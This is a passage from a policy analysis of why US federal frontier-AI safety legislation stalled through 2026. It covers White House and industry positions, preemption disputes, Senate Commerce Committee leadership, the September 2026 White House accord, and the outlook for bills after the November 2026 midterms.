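White House opposition is a fairly good explanation for why the compulsory bills of 2025 and 2026 have not become law. None of them reached the White House, so any effect came earlier, when Republican leaders decided whether to give floor time to a bill that Trump might veto. That effect is hard to separate from the leaders' own views, because Thune and Cruz were already wary of regulation.

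White House opposition does not explain why the bills of 2023 and 2024 failed. President Biden's administration had created the AI Safety Institute, so it had no obvious reason to oppose making the institute permanent. If anything, Biden's support hurt S. 4178, because Cruz saw the bill as an extension of Biden's AI policy. White House opposition is also a weak explanation for the 2026 bills that would write the center into law. The AI Action Plan called for the government to lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models, and H.R. 9363 would direct the center to do this. By then the center had also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

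### Lobbying and campaign money

The largest technology companies lobbied for the 2024 versions of the codification bills, but their support was not enough to overcome opposition from Cruz and a few colleagues. Industry lobbying is therefore not a simple explanation for the codification bills' defeat.

The companies had much more reason to fight compulsory rules, and events in the states suggest that such opposition can work. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. The industry strongly resisted the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The later state bills that CSIS examined left out the shutdown requirement. New York legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed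 it.

These states have no 60-vote rule like the Senate's, and Democrats control their governments. If strong provisions failed there too, Senate procedure cannot be the only reason they have failed in Congress. But Illinois adopted mandatory evaluations in 2026, so industry resistance does not always succeed.

The effect of campaign spending is harder to assess, because a threat to spend money against a member of Congress can work without being carried out. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that in the November 2026 elections, Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the AI industry, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups that favor stronger safety rules did well. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's money less as a result. But one competitive race is weak evidence, and South Carolina was part of a Democratic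 wave that also carried Kansas and Texas. Hashim did not think AI had decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

If fear of campaign spending was an important obstacle, more members should be willing to support mandatory testing in 2027 than in 2026. Even if more are, it would be hard to separate the effect of the spending from that of the new majority.

The industry was also divided by autumn 2026. Anthropic had proposed its own bill and OpenAI was backing the Senate talks, so members of Congress who opposed every compulsory rule could no longer claim that all the leading developers agreed with them.

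### Whether a weak law is better than none

Safety advocates have disagreed about how weak a law to accept. One argument for a weak law is that it creates an office with staff, data and experience, which a later Congress can strengthen. The opposing argument is that it lets Congress claim to have solved the problem and move on. Both are plausible, and there is no clear test of either because Congress has not passed a weak law.

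Preemption explains much of the disagreement. In 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize the letter in favor of a voluntary institute, a weak measure that left everything else in place. In 2026 the same group demanded major changes to the far stronger FRONTIER Act, partly because its preemption would have removed existing protections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected to the June draft for the same reason.

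Opposition from advocates may have made the June draft easier for Democrats to reject, but it does not explain why the voluntary bills failed. Weakening a compulsory bill does not guarantee its passage, since Cruz blocked even Senator Mark Warner's pared-down bill for an AI Safety Board.

### Committees, agencies and the people who run them

The bills that would impose mandatory requirements give authority to different bodies, including the Energy Department, a new office in the Commerce Department, and a new department. Each choice raised new objections, so supporters of one bill would not necessarily support the next.

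Rivalry between committees probably slowed the broadest proposals, which covered several committees' subjects. But each codification bill went to only one committee, won its approval and still did not become law, so rivalry cannot be the main cause.

The views of particular leaders explain more, and Cruz had more influence over the Senate bills than anyone else. He helped block codification in 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee, which he has chaired since January 2025, has not voted on S. 2938 or on S. 3952, the Senate's 2026 codification bill.

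Cruz could not stop the House from voting, but Republican leaders there never scheduled H.R. 9497 in 2024. In 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Leaders in both chambers had many other bills to schedule, and until the summer of 2026 few voters would have punished them for not bringing these bills to a vote.

A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. Senators can't tell from so broad a question which bill to support, since a voluntary standard and a ban on superintelligence could both count as guardrails. According to CSIS, legislators increasingly agree on what developers should do but still disagree about which companies, models and risks the rules should cover. Disagreements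 over such details have often held up legislation.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, which the six companies signed, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

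The accord set no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to some with the administration's task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took its place among the six. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company promised:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
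- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These promises resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, but the government cannot enforce them. They also set no date by which an auditor must finish, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a report at least every six months. A company could hire an auditor on December 30, receive its first report in 2028, and still meet the December deadline. The accord also omits some important developers. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models before release but is not among the six signers.

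Most of the earlier bills had stalled before the executive action of September 29, so it cannot have stopped them by easing the pressure to pass them. The 2024 bills had lapsed, S. 2938 had waited a year for a committee vote, and H.R. 9363 had waited three months for a House floor vote. Trump had signed an order on voluntary reviews in June, but the House Science Committee still approved H.R. 9363 afterward.

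The accord did not end the demand for legislation either. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for mandatory standards eight days later, and Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start" and proposed stronger legislation in November. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, instead presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Opponents of a bill can now argue that the companies are already hiring auditors and that Congress should wait for the results. That could take a long time because the results have no deadline.

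Over time, the accord might make a law easier to pass. CSIS found that the frontier AI laws states had enacted were mostly modest and similar to what companies already did. Once six large developers have auditors, a law requiring auditors would cost them less and meet less resistance. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. A law built on the accord would still have to specify who may serve as an auditor, when the auditor must report, and what happens if the report is bad.

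### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The morning after the election, with states still counting votes, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House.

The results also changed Democrats' incentives for the last weeks of the current Congress. Like Republicans in December 2024, they are about to take over, and those who expect to help write a stronger law in the spring have little reason to accept a weak one with broad preemption now. H.R. 9363 is a partial exception, since it would displace no state laws and would not stop the next Congress from going further. But its supporters still need space in a must-pass bill, and the last one, the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, was only 24 pages long.

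In January Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. That would be the most important change for these bills, because Cantwell could schedule a markup on mandatory standards and audits before release, which Cruz was unlikely to do. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) described Cantwell's framework as a bet that public anxiety and calls from parts of the industry for rules would move Congress. In the House, Democrats will take over both committees that received the FRONTIER Act, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored that act and H.R. 9363, will be in the minority and depend on Democrats to bring his bills up again.

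Cruz will still be able to object to unanimous consent, as he did in September. Democrats, with 56 seats, would then need four Republicans to end debate, even if they all voted together. Josh Hawley, who wrote the testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, is an obvious candidate to be one of them. Thune has accepted the idea of guardrails for frontier models, though probably not the ones Cantwell wants.

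Democrats are also preparing many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Some of these could compete with a frontier safety bill for committee time, and a popular measure to limit data centers might be easier to explain to voters. Democrats will also gain subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, promising a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and of "corrupt abuse of power" by Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department.

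That investigation could complicate AI legislation. S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill would all give new powers to the Commerce Department. Democrats who believe the department's current leadership is corrupt may not want it to decide which models companies can sell. They could set tighter limits on the secretary, require the Senate to confirm the head of the new office, or choose another agency, but each change would reopen questions earlier sponsors had settled.

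### The president's veto

Any bill that passes both chambers will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Hashim's highest estimates prove correct, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, assuming every member voted. By Brookings' count, presidents issued 103 regular vetoes between 1989 and 2022, and Congress overrode eight. Trump issued ten of those vetoes in 2019 and 2020, and Congress overrode one, his veto of the annual defense authorization act, which also contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Members were unwilling to let the defense bill fail, so attaching an AI measure to it can offer some protection against a veto as well as a way to reach a floor vote.

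Divided government makes a law harder to pass but far from impossible. The closest recent parallel is 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled both chambers during the last two years of President George W. Bush's term. That Congress enacted 460 public laws, far more than the divided Congress of 2023 and 2024. But most laws are less contentious than one that would let the government stop the release of a commercial product, so the total is a better guide to the chances of codifying CAISI than to the chances of licensing models.

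Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. The bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and would preempt less state law. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could discredit the advisers who opposed regulation and companies will become more careful about angering Congress. Parts of this forecast are well founded, since the new majority removes the committee chair who stood in the way and reduces the number of Republicans needed. But the timing looks optimistic, because the Senate has never passed any of these bills, Cantwell's framework did not yet have an enforcement mechanism when it came out, and a new Congress has to start each bill again in committee.

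The two sides have something to trade. Trump wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, which an executive order alone cannot do, and Democrats want mandatory safety rules, which they cannot enact without his signature or many Republican votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain varied after the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. A bill that preempted only the state rules it replaced, and only once the federal rules were in force, would answer the main objection advocates raised in 2026, but it would give the White House much less preemption than it asked for in March.
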